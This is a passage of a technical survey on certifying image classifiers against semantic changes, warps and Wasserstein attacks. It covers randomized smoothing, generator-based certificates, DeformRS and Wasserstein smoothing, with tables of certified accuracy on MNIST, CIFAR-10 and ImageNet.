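At σ = 0.5, matching the noise's size removes 35 points of the 46-point gap. At σ = 1.0 it removes only two, and most of the benefit comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions. Scaling the noise by the variance in each direction adds two to four points at both levels. With ordinary noise, the classifier answered "no smile" for nearly every noisy photograph, so its 45% does not indicate useful robustness.

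High certified accuracy is not entirely desirable here. Niazi and colleagues observe that shaped noise alters smiles and opens or closes mouths, so a smile detector should change its answer for some of those images. The other certificates cover changes that should not affect the correct label.

They also tested segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of a face photograph to one of 19 classes, such as skin, hair or lips. Without smoothing, the network labels 95.3% of pixels correctly. The certificates for segmentation have a fixed radius of 0.67σ in the rescaled coordinates.

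| σ | Certified pixels, ordinary noise | Certified pixels, shaped noise | Overlap, ordinary noise | Overlap, shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 94.0% | 60.8% | 73.4% |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 84.3% | 5.4% | 57.4% |
| 1.0 | 27.0% | 67.8% | 2.1% | 35.6% |

Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. It is averaged over the classes, so small features such as eyebrows count as much as hair. It falls much faster than pixel accuracy. Even with shaped noise, large parts of the face remain certified after small features no longer are.

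For ImageNet, Niazi and colleagues added the noise to concept activations that a network extracts from each photograph, rather than to the pixels. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.8% with shaped noise and zero with ordinary noise. The certificate covers changes to the activations but does not identify which changes to a photograph would produce them.

The method uses pixel distance to find similar images. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that this suits aligned face portraits better than ordinary photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

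### Certificates for what a generator can draw

An image generator turns a short vector of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Moving the code in a suitable direction may add fog to a street scene or close a face's eyes. A certificate can then cover a region of codes instead of a region of pixel values.

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) modeled changes that can't be written as equations. They trained a generator g on pairs of original and changed images, such as photographs of one scene under different lighting. For an image x, the allowed changes are all images g(z, x) whose code z has a length below some limit. They used these sets with randomized smoothing to certify classifiers against common corruptions and segmentation networks against lighting changes.

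Wong and Kolter also measured how closely the set matches real changes. For each real changed image, they searched for the allowed code that best reproduces it and recorded the remaining error. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this error averaged 0.005. If it is a mean squared error, as their definition suggests, the typical difference is about 7% of the pixel range. Most real corruptions therefore lie near the certified set but outside it, so the certificate alone does not cover them.

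*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applies Gaussian noise directly to the latent code of a face generator. The noise strength can differ along each direction that changes a facial attribute. As with the ellipsoids of Niazi and colleagues, rescaling the directions reduces the problem to ordinary smoothing, and the certified codes form an ellipsoid. Using the certificate for a photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it, and the guarantee does not cover any reconstruction error.

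GCert, from Yuan, Wang and Su's *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), avoids sampling. It represents a change as a straight line segment between two latent codes, one for the original image and one for the image with the largest permitted change. If the generator and classifier consist of piecewise linear layers, an algorithm can follow the segment through both networks exactly and find every point at which the label changes. The calculation is fast because it tracks a line instead of a high-dimensional region. It took under four seconds per digit for the largest MNIST networks tested.

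GCert computed how far a digit could turn before these networks changed its label. The average was 41° for a small network and 90° for a deeper one trained on transformed digits. For face recognition, GCert bounded the share of each segment on which the network kept its decision about whether two photographs show the same person. That share was between 60% and 70% when the person's eyes closed or glasses were added, and at least 97.6% when the head turned. With a faster, approximate calculation, GCert certified that a driving network kept its steering decision for 96.2% of images under light fog and 61.7% under heavy fog.

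Yuan and colleagues consider probabilistic certificates less suitable for safety-critical uses because they leave a small chance of error. Their own guarantee removes that chance only for images that the generator produces, so it covers all real rotations of up to 30° only if the segment contains every one of them. Yuan and colleagues argue that the segment does if the generator is continuous, by which they mean that distances between codes and distances between images stay within a constant factor of each other. But a generator can meet that condition and still produce a path of images that misses real rotations.

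Yuan and colleagues encourage continuity with a training penalty that pulls each intermediate image towards a weighted average of the two end images. If training minimized this penalty completely, the intermediate images would be cross-fades between the upright and the rotated digit instead of rotations by intermediate angles. The generator's ordinary training objective counteracts this but does not guarantee the result. They also ran 10,000 checks on intermediate images from segments for shifts, rotations, scalings and shears, and in every case the intermediate image differed from the ends by no more than the ends differed from each other. These checks support the method, but they do not show that the segment contains every real intermediate image.

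The same uncertainty affects GCert's comparison with DeepG, a deterministic verifier that computes a range of values for each pixel of a rotated image. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, the average range was 0.120 wide for DeepG and 0.075 for GCert. DeepG's ranges contain some images that no rotation produces, which makes them wider than necessary. GCert's ranges could be narrower either because they are more precise or because the generator leaves out some real rotations.

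### Voting over synthesized radar views

A generator can also produce the random copies for a vote that carries no certificate. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from the echoes of its own signals. A vehicle's appearance in such an image depends strongly on the radar's direction. The system uses a diffusion model to redraw the vehicle in a possibly attacked image from several random directions, then returns the label that the classifier gives most often to these new views.

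The test used 500 images of ten types of ground vehicle. With ten synthesized views, voting raised accuracy without an attack from 90.0% to 94.7%. A strong gradient-based attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, while voting kept it at 94.2%. Against an attack that adds three physically plausible radar reflections, accuracy was 85.6% with voting and 30.5% for the undefended model.

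Brignac and colleagues call the method semantic smoothing, but they measure only empirical robust accuracy and derive no certified radius. The theorems for randomized smoothing do not supply one, because the attacker changes the image that enters the generator, and there is no bound on how much the synthesized views change in response. Ten votes would also be too few, since even a unanimous result would show only that pA is above 0.501 at 99.9% confidence.

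The comparison with ordinary pixel noise is also less informative than it appears, because accuracy with pixel noise fell from 99.5% at σ = 0.002 to 28.9% at σ = 0.01 even without an attack, which suggests that the classifier had not trained on noisy images. More importantly, the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the generator and classifier together. An attacker who knows the defence could look for a perturbation that still works after the generator synthesises new views, and Brignac and colleagues leave that test to future work.

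## Can smoothing certify arbitrary warps of an image?

A vector-field deformation gives each pixel its own displacement, so it can bend a handwritten stroke or stretch one side of a face. Rotations, shifts and scalings are special cases. The deformed image's value at pixel position p is the original image's value at p + v(p), where v(p) is the displacement, interpolated if that point falls between pixels.

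Randomized smoothing can provide a single certificate against arbitrary warps, including rotation, scaling and bending, but only for warps too small to notice. The theorem behind the certificate also assumes that the classifier has the clean image, whereas attackers normally submit an image they have already warped.

### Attacks that bend an image

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, search for a displacement field that makes a network give a chosen wrong label. They minimize the sum of a term that measures how far the network is from giving that label and a term that adds up the differences between neighbouring displacements, which keeps the warp smooth. With full access to the networks, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on three MNIST networks and at least 98.8% on two CIFAR-10 networks.

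*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that such attacks tend to rearrange pixels within a few small regions, no matter how heavily the search penalizes roughness. They therefore do not necessarily change an object's shape.

The size of a field is also not a distance between images. As *ADef* (2018) points out, two fields of different sizes can produce the same picture. For example, displacements inside a uniformly black area do not change the image.

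### Noise on the coordinates

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to the positions from which the pixels are read. Let I(x, q) be the image obtained by reading x at a list of positions q, one for each pixel. If p is the ordinary grid, I(x, p) is x itself. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to I(x, p + ε), where ε contains a random displacement for each pixel.

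Theorem 1 of *DeformRS* states that the label stays the same when p changes to p + ψ, for any displacement field ψ that satisfies the condition for the chosen noise:

‖ψ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

‖ψ‖₁ ≤ λ(pA − pB) for uniform noise between −λ and λ.

Here ‖ψ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared horizontal and vertical displacements, and ‖ψ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values.

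For a fixed image, the base classifier's output depends only on the positions, so the Gaussian case is the theorem of Cohen and colleagues with positions in place of pixel values. In the uniform case, the noise fills a box with sides of length 2λ. Shifting the box by ψ moves at most a fraction ‖ψ‖₁/(2λ) of the probability outside the original box. The top label can lose at most this much probability and the runner-up can gain at most this much, which gives the condition.

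Corollary 1 applies the same two formulas to the parameters that generate a field. A rotation has one parameter, a shift has two, and an affine map, which can combine rotation, scaling, shear and shift, has six. For smooth warps, Alfarra and colleagues build the horizontal and vertical displacements from four slowly varying cosine waves each, so eight coefficients describe the whole warp.

### When the image arrives already warped

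The theorem compares the smoothed classifier's predictions at p and at p + ψ. Computing the second prediction requires interpolating the clean image x once, at p + ψ + ε. But if an attacker submits the already warped image y = I(x, p + ψ), the classifier can only interpolate y at p + ε, which generally gives a different result.

One reason is the interpolation error already described for rotations. Another is that displacement fields do not simply add. The attacker's field has already displaced the pixel of y at p + ε(p), so the relevant displacement is ψ(p + ε(p)) instead of ψ(p). The two are equal for a uniform shift but generally not for a bend. Parameters can also fail to add: enlarging an image by 20% twice enlarges it by 44%, but adding the two changes, as the corollary does, gives 40%.

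The theorem holds for every base classifier, including one that labels images correctly after one interpolation and wrongly after two. On the clean image, its vote would be unanimous and the certified radius as large as the sampling allows. But submitting an already warped image could change the label, because smoothing would interpolate it a second time.

*GSmooth* uses a stronger definition of a certificate, which requires the smoothed classifier to keep its label when its input is the transformed image. Alfarra and colleagues instead assume an attacker who controls only the transformation's parameters. This assumption would fit a simulator that applies the attacker's warp and the random warp to the clean image in one step. They acknowledge that several earlier methods are not directly comparable because their threat model differs.

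For rotations, *DeformRS* does essentially the same calculation as BaseSPT, the heuristic of Fischer and colleagues. BaseSPT's predicted label changed for 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images when they were rotated by less than the computed radius. The networks in *DeformRS* were trained differently and used different noise, so their failure rate could differ, but the paper's theorem does not rule out such failures.

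### Results for each kind of warp

The table gives certified accuracy in this weaker sense. Alfarra and colleagues trained each base classifier on the same kind of warp they certified it against, and used 100,000 random copies of each image. For single transformations, they reported the best result among several noise levels.

| Warp | Parameters | Noise | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
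| Rotation | 1 | Uniform | 96.9% (±30°) | 91.8% (±10°) | 39.0% (±10°) |
| Scaling | 1 | Uniform | 98.7% (±20%) | 90.3% (±20%) | 42.8% (±15%) |
| Shift up to 5 pixels | 2 | Gaussian | 99.2% | 88.8% | 48.2% |
| Rotation ±2° with shear up to 2% | 6 | Gaussian | – | 91.3% | 43.6% |
| Rotation ±10°, scaling ±20%, shift up to 4 pixels (MNIST) or 5 (CIFAR-10) | 6 | Gaussian | 79.8% | 50.4% | – |
| Cosine warp, coefficient radius 0.2 | 8 | Gaussian | 90% | 80% | – |
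| Any field, radius 2 pixels | 1,568 (MNIST) or 2,048 (CIFAR-10) | Gaussian | 90% | 60% | – |

For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, the 91.8% is far above the 70.6% that Li and colleagues certified. However, their certificate covers images that have already been rotated, which requires pixel noise. Without this requirement, certifying 10° takes a pA of only 0.59 if the random angles lie between −54° and 54°.

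The ImageNet result for shifts is lower than the 63.3% that Alfarra and colleagues list for an earlier version of Li and colleagues' method. They attribute the gap to a poorly trained base classifier, since accuracy was only about 52% even at radius zero.

Certifying against more kinds of warp at once reduces the size of the warps that can be certified, even for affine warps, which have only six parameters. On MNIST, the affine classifier reaches 90% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3, in coordinates where the image runs from −1 to 1. This radius allows a rotation of 12°, a scaling of 21% or a shift of 4.2 pixels, but not all three at once. A classifier certified only against rotation keeps at least 80% certified accuracy at 100°.

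The cosine certificate is harder to interpret, because a bound on eight coefficients does not correspond to a familiar range of angles or distances. Alfarra and colleagues show samples of warped images instead. Some of the digits resemble different handwriting, and some of the colour pictures look rippled.

### Why covering every field costs so much

A vector-field radius of 2 limits the combined norm of the displacements of all pixels in the image. One pixel may move by two pixels, or four may move by one pixel each, if the rest stay still. If all the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image move equally, each may move by only a sixteenth of a pixel.

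A uniform shift of two pixels moves each of the N × M pixels by a distance of 2, so its norm is

√(4NM) = 2√(NM).

This is 56 for an MNIST digit, 64 for a CIFAR-10 image and 448 for a 224 × 224 image. Alfarra and colleagues give √(2NM), which is too small, but they correctly conclude that such shifts lie far outside the certified radius. A rotation stays within a radius of 2 only if its angle is at most about 0.36° on MNIST and 0.27° on CIFAR-10.

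Alfarra and colleagues describe the warps this certificate covers as imperceptible, but argue that certifying them is useful because attacks can take this form.

More noise does not solve the problem. The strongest noise plotted for CIFAR-10 moves each pixel by a random amount with a standard deviation of 14.4 pixels in each direction. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is then 55, even if every copy gets the same label. That is too small to certify a two-pixel shift of the whole image.

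The average certified radius on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.7 at σ = 1.6 pixels to 14.6 at σ = 14.4 pixels. Noise this strong scatters pixels across much of a 32-pixel-wide image, so the classifier was probably relying more on colours than on shapes. MNIST digits have no distinctive colours, and their average radius fell from 4.0 at σ = 1.4 pixels to 1.1 at σ = 4.2 pixels.

A uniform shift has a large norm because its displacements are treated as unrelated numbers. Two parameters fully describe the shift, and with noise on those two, the classifier reaches 88.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for shifts of up to five pixels. A useful certificate for visible warps therefore has to restrict the family of warps.

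### Bounding smooth warps without sampling

Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, limit each pixel's displacement instead of the total. No pixel may move by more than δ horizontally or vertically, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ in either direction. A small γ forces the warp to be smooth, and γ = 0 allows only uniform shifts.

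The method first calculates the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take. Within a square formed by four original pixels, bilinear interpolation reaches its extremes on the boundary of the region where the pixel may land. Checking a few points on that boundary therefore gives the exact limits for a greyscale image.

These limits still allow neighbouring pixels to move in unrelated ways. To use γ, Ruoss and colleagues also bound each pixel value by linear functions of its displacement, then add the smoothness limits as constraints. A verifier checks whether any image that satisfies all the constraints could change the network's label.

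This proof covers images after warping, because the pixel bounds already include interpolation and the network does not warp its input again. The table gives certification rates for two small networks on 100 images from each dataset, with a solver limit of five minutes per image. The rates may count only images that the network labels correctly, so they are not directly comparable with certified accuracy.

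| Largest displacement δ | Largest difference γ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pixels | No limit | 97% | 47% |
| 0.3 pixels | 0.1 | 98% | 56% |
| 0.3 pixels | 0.01 | 99% | 70% |
| 0.5 pixels | No limit | 76% | 32% |
| 0.5 pixels | 0.1 | 85% | 47% |
| 0.5 pixels | 0.01 | 88% | 53% |

*DeformRS* and Ruoss and colleagues each certify some warps that the other does not. If every pixel of an MNIST digit moves by half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, the field has a norm of about 20, ten times the *DeformRS* radius of 2. But that radius allows a single pixel to move by two pixels, which Ruoss and colleagues' limits exclude.

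Certification mostly fails for larger displacements. For another MNIST network, with no smoothness limit, the certification rate fell from 50% at δ = 0.5 to 5% at δ = 0.9. Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialized methods for rotations, which move an image's corners a long way. Ignoring pixels that leave the frame, limits of δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 cover rotations of an MNIST digit only up to about 2°.

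They did not certify ImageNet networks. Calculating the linear bounds took 236 seconds per image, but they thought the main obstacle was the lack of networks that were both accurate and provably robust.

### Later work and medical images

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, used *DeformRS* to test whether certified robustness carries over to new kinds of images. They trained networks on several image domains and tested them on a domain left out of training. Robustness to five deformations, including rotation, shifts and scaling, carried over. These certificates are also restricted to clean images. The point-cloud version, 3DeformRS, avoids resampling because its points need not lie on a grid.

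Elastic warps are especially relevant to medical images because organs differ in shape between patients. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* (2019) combines a displacement for every pixel with smooth changes in intensity to mislead a network that outlines organs. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) trains such networks with smooth adversarial warps that preserve the anatomy's layout. Neither paper provides a robustness certificate.

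To help plan facial feminization surgery, *AutoFFS* (2026) deliberately warps a scan, moving a grid of control points until several classifiers change their answer to a chosen label. Corollary 1 of *DeformRS* would apply to control points as it does to cosine coefficients, but it would still require the clean scan.

The word "certified" can also refer to the warp itself. *Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (2026) certifies that the warp used to align one scan with another never folds over itself. In tests on 20 cases, its method produced no folded cells, while the registration program NiftyReg produced an average of 29,573. The certificate does not cover whether a classifier would give the warped scan the same label.

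Niazi and colleagues want to cover changes such as a slightly larger or smaller lesion in an X-ray. But their noise changes pixel values along directions found in the data, and their certificate does not specify how far tissue may move.

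## How does noise on flows between pixels certify against Wasserstein attacks?

The Wasserstein distance weighs each move by the amount of intensity that moves. A displacement field instead counts every pixel equally, so moving a piece of black background counts as much as moving part of a handwritten stroke. Wasserstein smoothing certifies images against small Wasserstein changes by adding random flows of intensity between neighbouring pixels. Flows add exactly, so the proof avoids the resampling that complicates certification for rotations and warps. However, the certified distances are very small.

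### Distance as intensity moved

To compare two images, first divide each by its total intensity, so that its pixel values sum to 1. A transport plan then lists the amount Π(i, j) that moves from each pixel i to each pixel j. The amounts leaving a pixel must add up to its value in the first image x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in the second image x′. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

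W(x, x′) = min Σ Π(i, j) d(i, j),

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two pixels. Moving 10% of the intensity by one pixel costs 0.1, and so does moving 5% by two pixels.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, introduced attacks limited by Wasserstein distance. Each step changes the image to increase the network's error, then projects it back to a nearby image within the permitted distance. Exact projection is slow, so they use a fast approximation. With a limit of 0.1, the attack cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. On MNIST, it made a standard network misclassify half the digits at a distance of 0.5.

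Later attacks are much stronger. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) computes the projection exactly. The approximate projection produces changes well below the limit. On 100 MNIST digits with a limit of 0.5, it moved the images by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the exact projection. The table gives accuracy under both attacks. Wong and colleagues trained the "adversarially trained" networks on examples from their own attack.

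| Network | Distance limit | Approximate projection | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.1 | 96.5% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, standard | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 95.0% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.005 | 85.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.005 | 81.5% | 42.2% |

The adversarially trained MNIST network had learned to resist one particular attack, and the stronger attack fooled it more often than the standard network.

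Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that the definition also left a loophole. It divides each image by its total intensity before measuring distance, so dimming an image adds no distance. Dividing every pixel value by 30 made the adversarially trained network misclassify 86% of the MNIST test set at a distance of zero. They therefore require the attacked image to keep its total intensity. A classifier that first divides each image by its total would also close the loophole.

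Unlike smoothing, some deterministic verifiers start from a range of values for each pixel, which makes it hard for them to certify against Wasserstein attacks. Emptying a single pixel into its neighbours, or filling it from them, changes the image by only a small Wasserstein distance. Wong and colleagues conclude that each pixel's range soon includes its smallest and largest possible values, and the resulting bounds prove nothing.

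### Four pixels in a row

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, derived what they describe as the first certified defence against these attacks. Their idea is easiest to see in an image that is a single row of pixels. Take two images with the following values:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second image | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

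To turn the first image into the second, pixel 1 must lose 0.2, which can only go to pixel 2. Pixel 2 keeps 0.1 and passes the other 0.1 to pixel 3, which also receives 0.1 from pixel 4. If movement to the right is positive, the three flows between neighbours are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Their absolute values add up to 0.4, which is the Wasserstein distance.

When the pixels form a single row, only one set of net flows turns the first image into the second. The flow from pixel i to pixel i + 1 is the sum of the first i pixels in the first image minus the sum of the first i pixels in the second.

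We can therefore describe every image by the flows that produce it from a fixed reference image. If the reference has all its intensity in pixel 1, the first image has flows (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the second has (0.7, 0.4, 0.1). The L1 distance between these lists, the sum of the absolute differences, is again 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. A Wasserstein attack is an L1 perturbation in flow space, the space of all such lists, and smoothing theorems for L1 distance already exist.

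### From a row to a grid

On a grid, intensity can flow between horizontal and vertical neighbours. A 28 × 28 MNIST digit has 1,512 such flows, far fewer than the 614,656 entries of a full transport plan. To apply a list of flows δ to an image x, add to each pixel what flows in and subtract what flows out. Write the result as Δ(x, δ). Applying two lists in a row is the same as applying their sum:

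Δ(Δ(x, δ), δ′) = Δ(x, δ + δ′).

This is the rule for additive transformations, and here it holds exactly on the pixel grid. Some pixel values may become negative, but the base classifier can accept them.

On a grid, different flows can produce the same image. For example, sending 0.1 of pixel mass around a square of four pixels leaves the image unchanged, although the flow has an L1 norm of 0.4. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes the flows that produce the same image as a fibre in flow space. The norm of an arbitrary flow from one image to another is therefore only an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between them.

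Levine and Feizi prove that the smallest norm of any flow that turns one image into another equals the Wasserstein distance between them, when the distance between pixels is the number of horizontal and vertical steps. Any move between two pixels can follow a path of that length through neighbours, so adding up the paths of an optimal transport plan gives a flow whose norm is no larger than the Wasserstein distance. Conversely, any flow between neighbours is a set of moves of length one, so the Wasserstein distance is no larger than the flow's norm.

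### The certificate

The smoothed classifier adds independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow, applies the result to the image and takes a vote. If an attacker changes x into an image at distance ρ, then by the result above, some flow of L1 norm ρ connects the two. Smoothing the attacked image is therefore the same as smoothing x with the noise shifted by that flow.

The density of Laplace noise falls exponentially with the L1 norm, so a shift of ρ changes it by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ) at any point. The top label's share can fall by at most this factor, and the runner-up's share can rise by at most this factor. The label is safe if

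pA ≥ e^(2√2ρ/σ) pB.

Wong and colleagues measure the distance between pixels in a straight line instead of counting steps. A diagonal neighbour is then √2 pixels away instead of two steps. The number of steps between two pixels is never more than √2 times the straight-line distance, so dividing the certified radius by √2 makes it valid for their attack. With p for the lower bound on pA, and 1 − p in place of pB, the radius is

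(σ/4) ln(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.0115.

As with pixel noise, the guarantee applies to each image separately. If an attacker produced the received image by changing an unknown original by less than the certified radius, the received image's certificate also covers that original.

The certificate assumes that the original and attacked images have the same total intensity. For colour images, each channel must keep its own total, because the attack moves no intensity between channels. Levine and Feizi add separate noise to the flows in each channel. Their certificate does not cover a tint change that makes an image redder and less blue.

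### Why flow noise does less damage

Laplace noise on the pixel values can also certify against Wasserstein attacks. Moving an amount m from one pixel to another changes the two values by at most 2m in total, so an L1 certificate of radius R covers Wasserstein distances up to R/2. For the same vote, the certified radius is √2 times smaller than with flow noise.

Flow noise also tends to leave the base classifier with a clearer image than pixel noise does. For example, the total intensity of a patch of k × k pixels might show whether part of a digit passes through it. Pixel noise adds k² independent errors to this total, with a combined variance of k²σ². With flow noise, exchanges inside the patch cancel out and only the 4k flows across its border change the total, so the variance is 4kσ², which grows with the patch's perimeter rather than its area.

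Flow noise has a quarter of the variance of pixel noise for a patch 16 pixels wide, the same variance for a patch four pixels wide, and four times the variance for a single pixel. It therefore suits classifiers that rely on shapes several pixels wide rather than on fine detail. On MNIST with σ = 0.02, the base classifier labelled 79.7% of noisy digits correctly with flow noise and 67.1% with pixel noise.

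### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi used 10,000 random copies per image and 95% confidence. The median radius in the table is the largest distance for which at least half of the test images have a correct certificate.

| Images | σ | Accuracy, flow noise | Median radius, flow noise | Accuracy, pixel noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
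| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.4% | 0.000179 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 68.8% | 0.000209 | – | – |

The best median on MNIST is 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise. The formulas explain a factor of √2 of this 2.1-fold gain, and the clearer votes explain the rest.

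At σ = 0.005, the number of samples limits the median. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound p at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/10,000), or 0.9997. The formula then gives a radius of 0.00125 × ln(0.9997/0.0003), or about 0.0101, which is the most that 10,000 samples can certify and equals the reported median. If one copy got a different label, the radius would fall to 0.0096. For at least half of the digits, therefore, all the copies got the same label, and more samples might have certified larger distances. With 100,000 copies the ceiling would be 0.0130, slightly below the best median. The median for the smallest noise level on CIFAR-10 is also at its ceiling.

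### How small these distances are

An average MNIST digit has about the same total intensity as 100 white pixels, so a radius of 0.0132 allows an attacker to move the intensity of about 1.3 white pixels by one pixel. For an average CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.000223 corresponds to moving about 80 grey levels in a single colour channel by one pixel. Rounding a continuous-valued image to 256 levels per channel would typically require a radius of at least 0.001, more than four times as large.

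Shifting a whole digit by one pixel moves all its intensity by one pixel and costs exactly 1, as long as none of it leaves the frame. That is about 76 times the best MNIST median. Hu and colleagues measured the average cost of several common changes to MNIST digits:

| Change | Distance | Multiple of 0.0132 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, kernel 3 pixels wide | 0.3 | 23 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.5 | 38 |
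| Rotation by 20° | 1.5 | 114 |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 1.0 | 76 |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 4.2 | 318 |

A single limit on Wasserstein distance covers small shifts, rotations and blurs together, without a list of permitted transformations. But the certified radii are too small to include any change in the table. By contrast, smoothing directly over shifts certified nearly all MNIST digits for shifts of up to eight pixels, under the idealized padding rule.

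Training against Wasserstein attacks has not solved this problem either. Hu and colleagues trained networks on examples from their stronger attack, then tested them on ordinary shifts, rotations and blurs. On MNIST images shifted by 20%, accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a standard network. The training clearly helped only against blur on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5% for a kernel three pixels wide. They suggest restricting the attacker to smooth movements of intensity, which would exclude many changes that do not occur naturally.

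### The gap between certificates and attacks

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed MNIST classifier with the method of Wong and colleagues. They estimated the direction of each attack step from 128 noisy copies of the image, then used a vote over 10,000 copies to decide whether the attack had succeeded, counting abstentions as errors. The median distance needed to fool the classifier was about 100 times the median certified radius.

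Part of the gap exists because the attack is weak. Hu and colleagues' attack reduced the average distance needed to fool a standard MNIST network from 0.443 to 0.135, a factor of about three. A similar reduction for the smoothed classifier would still leave about a thirtyfold gap, but stronger attacks may affect smoothed and standard networks differently.

On MNIST, smoothing gave higher accuracy than adversarial training against small attacks and lower accuracy against large ones. On CIFAR-10, smoothing was better than no defence but worse than adversarial training. These comparisons use the older attack, which made adversarially trained networks look much more robust than they were.

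Levine and Feizi's proof is also looser than it needs to be. It applies the factor e^(√2ρ/σ) twice, once to lower the top label's share and once to raise the runner-up's. It is enough to apply the factor once to the combined share of all the wrong labels, 1 − p, and require that the result stay below one half. The same step gave the certificate for blur with exponential noise. The straight-line radius then becomes

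(σ/2) ln(1/(2(1 − p))),

which is never smaller than the original radius and approaches twice its size as the vote becomes unanimous. With the same votes, the best median would rise from 0.0132 to about 0.023 on MNIST, and from 0.000223 to about 0.00038 on CIFAR-10. That is a useful gain at no cost, but a one-pixel shift would still be more than 40 times too large.

Few later papers certify single images in Wasserstein distance. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* presents another method for doing so. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) gives larger L1 certificates for pixel values, without the sampling error of a random vote. Similar noise on flows might give larger Wasserstein radii, but nobody appears to have tried it. An extension to flows would have to account for the many different flows that produce the same image.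 This does not matter with additive noise, because every choice of flow leads to the same distribution of noisy images.

### Heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a single row of measurements, so each change has only one possible flow and the √2 adjustment is unnecessary. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) develops an attack for such recordings and tests Wasserstein smoothing against it. The attack first limits the change to each measurement and then limits the Wasserstein distance. Its highest success rates on three ECG datasets were 62%, 74% and 100%.

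With σ = 0.01, the reported certified accuracy is up to 100% for distances below 0.01, falls as the distance increases and levels off above 0.1. The 100% is higher than any unsmoothed network's accuracy on unchanged recordings from the three collections, so it may refer only to recordings that the network already classified correctly.

The certificates are also statistically weaker than those for images, because Wang and colleagues use the network's average score over only 100 random copies instead of a lower confidence bound. At 95% confidence, 100 unanimous votes with σ = 0.01 can certify a distance of at most 0.012. Certifying a distance of 0.1 with the original formula would require the wrong labels' combined share to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which no practical number of samples could establish.

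Wang and colleagues then applied smoothing with σ = 0.1 to attacked recordings that the network had misclassified. Smoothing restored the correct label for some of them when the attack was small. Above a distance of about 0.06, the gain was limited and stayed roughly constant, although the changes at that distance were still hard to see. When the attack could change each measurement by up to 0.2, smoothing helped little at any distance. They conclude that time series need a stronger method designed for them.

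### Wasserstein distance between datasets

Some papers use the Wasserstein distance to compare whole data distributions. It then measures the average amount by which complete images change, instead of how far intensity moves within one image. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies a classifier's overall accuracy when the data distribution shifts in this way, and distinguishes this from defences against Wasserstein attacks on single images.

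Their classifier adds noise to each image once and returns a single answer, without a vote. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the average change is at most ε. The accuracy can then fall by at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

An average change of a tenth of σ lowers accuracy by at most four percentage points. The change can be measured in pixel values or, for additive transformations, in parameters such as colour balance. If the noise chooses every hue with equal probability, shifting an image's hue does not change the distribution of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds for hue shifts of any size.

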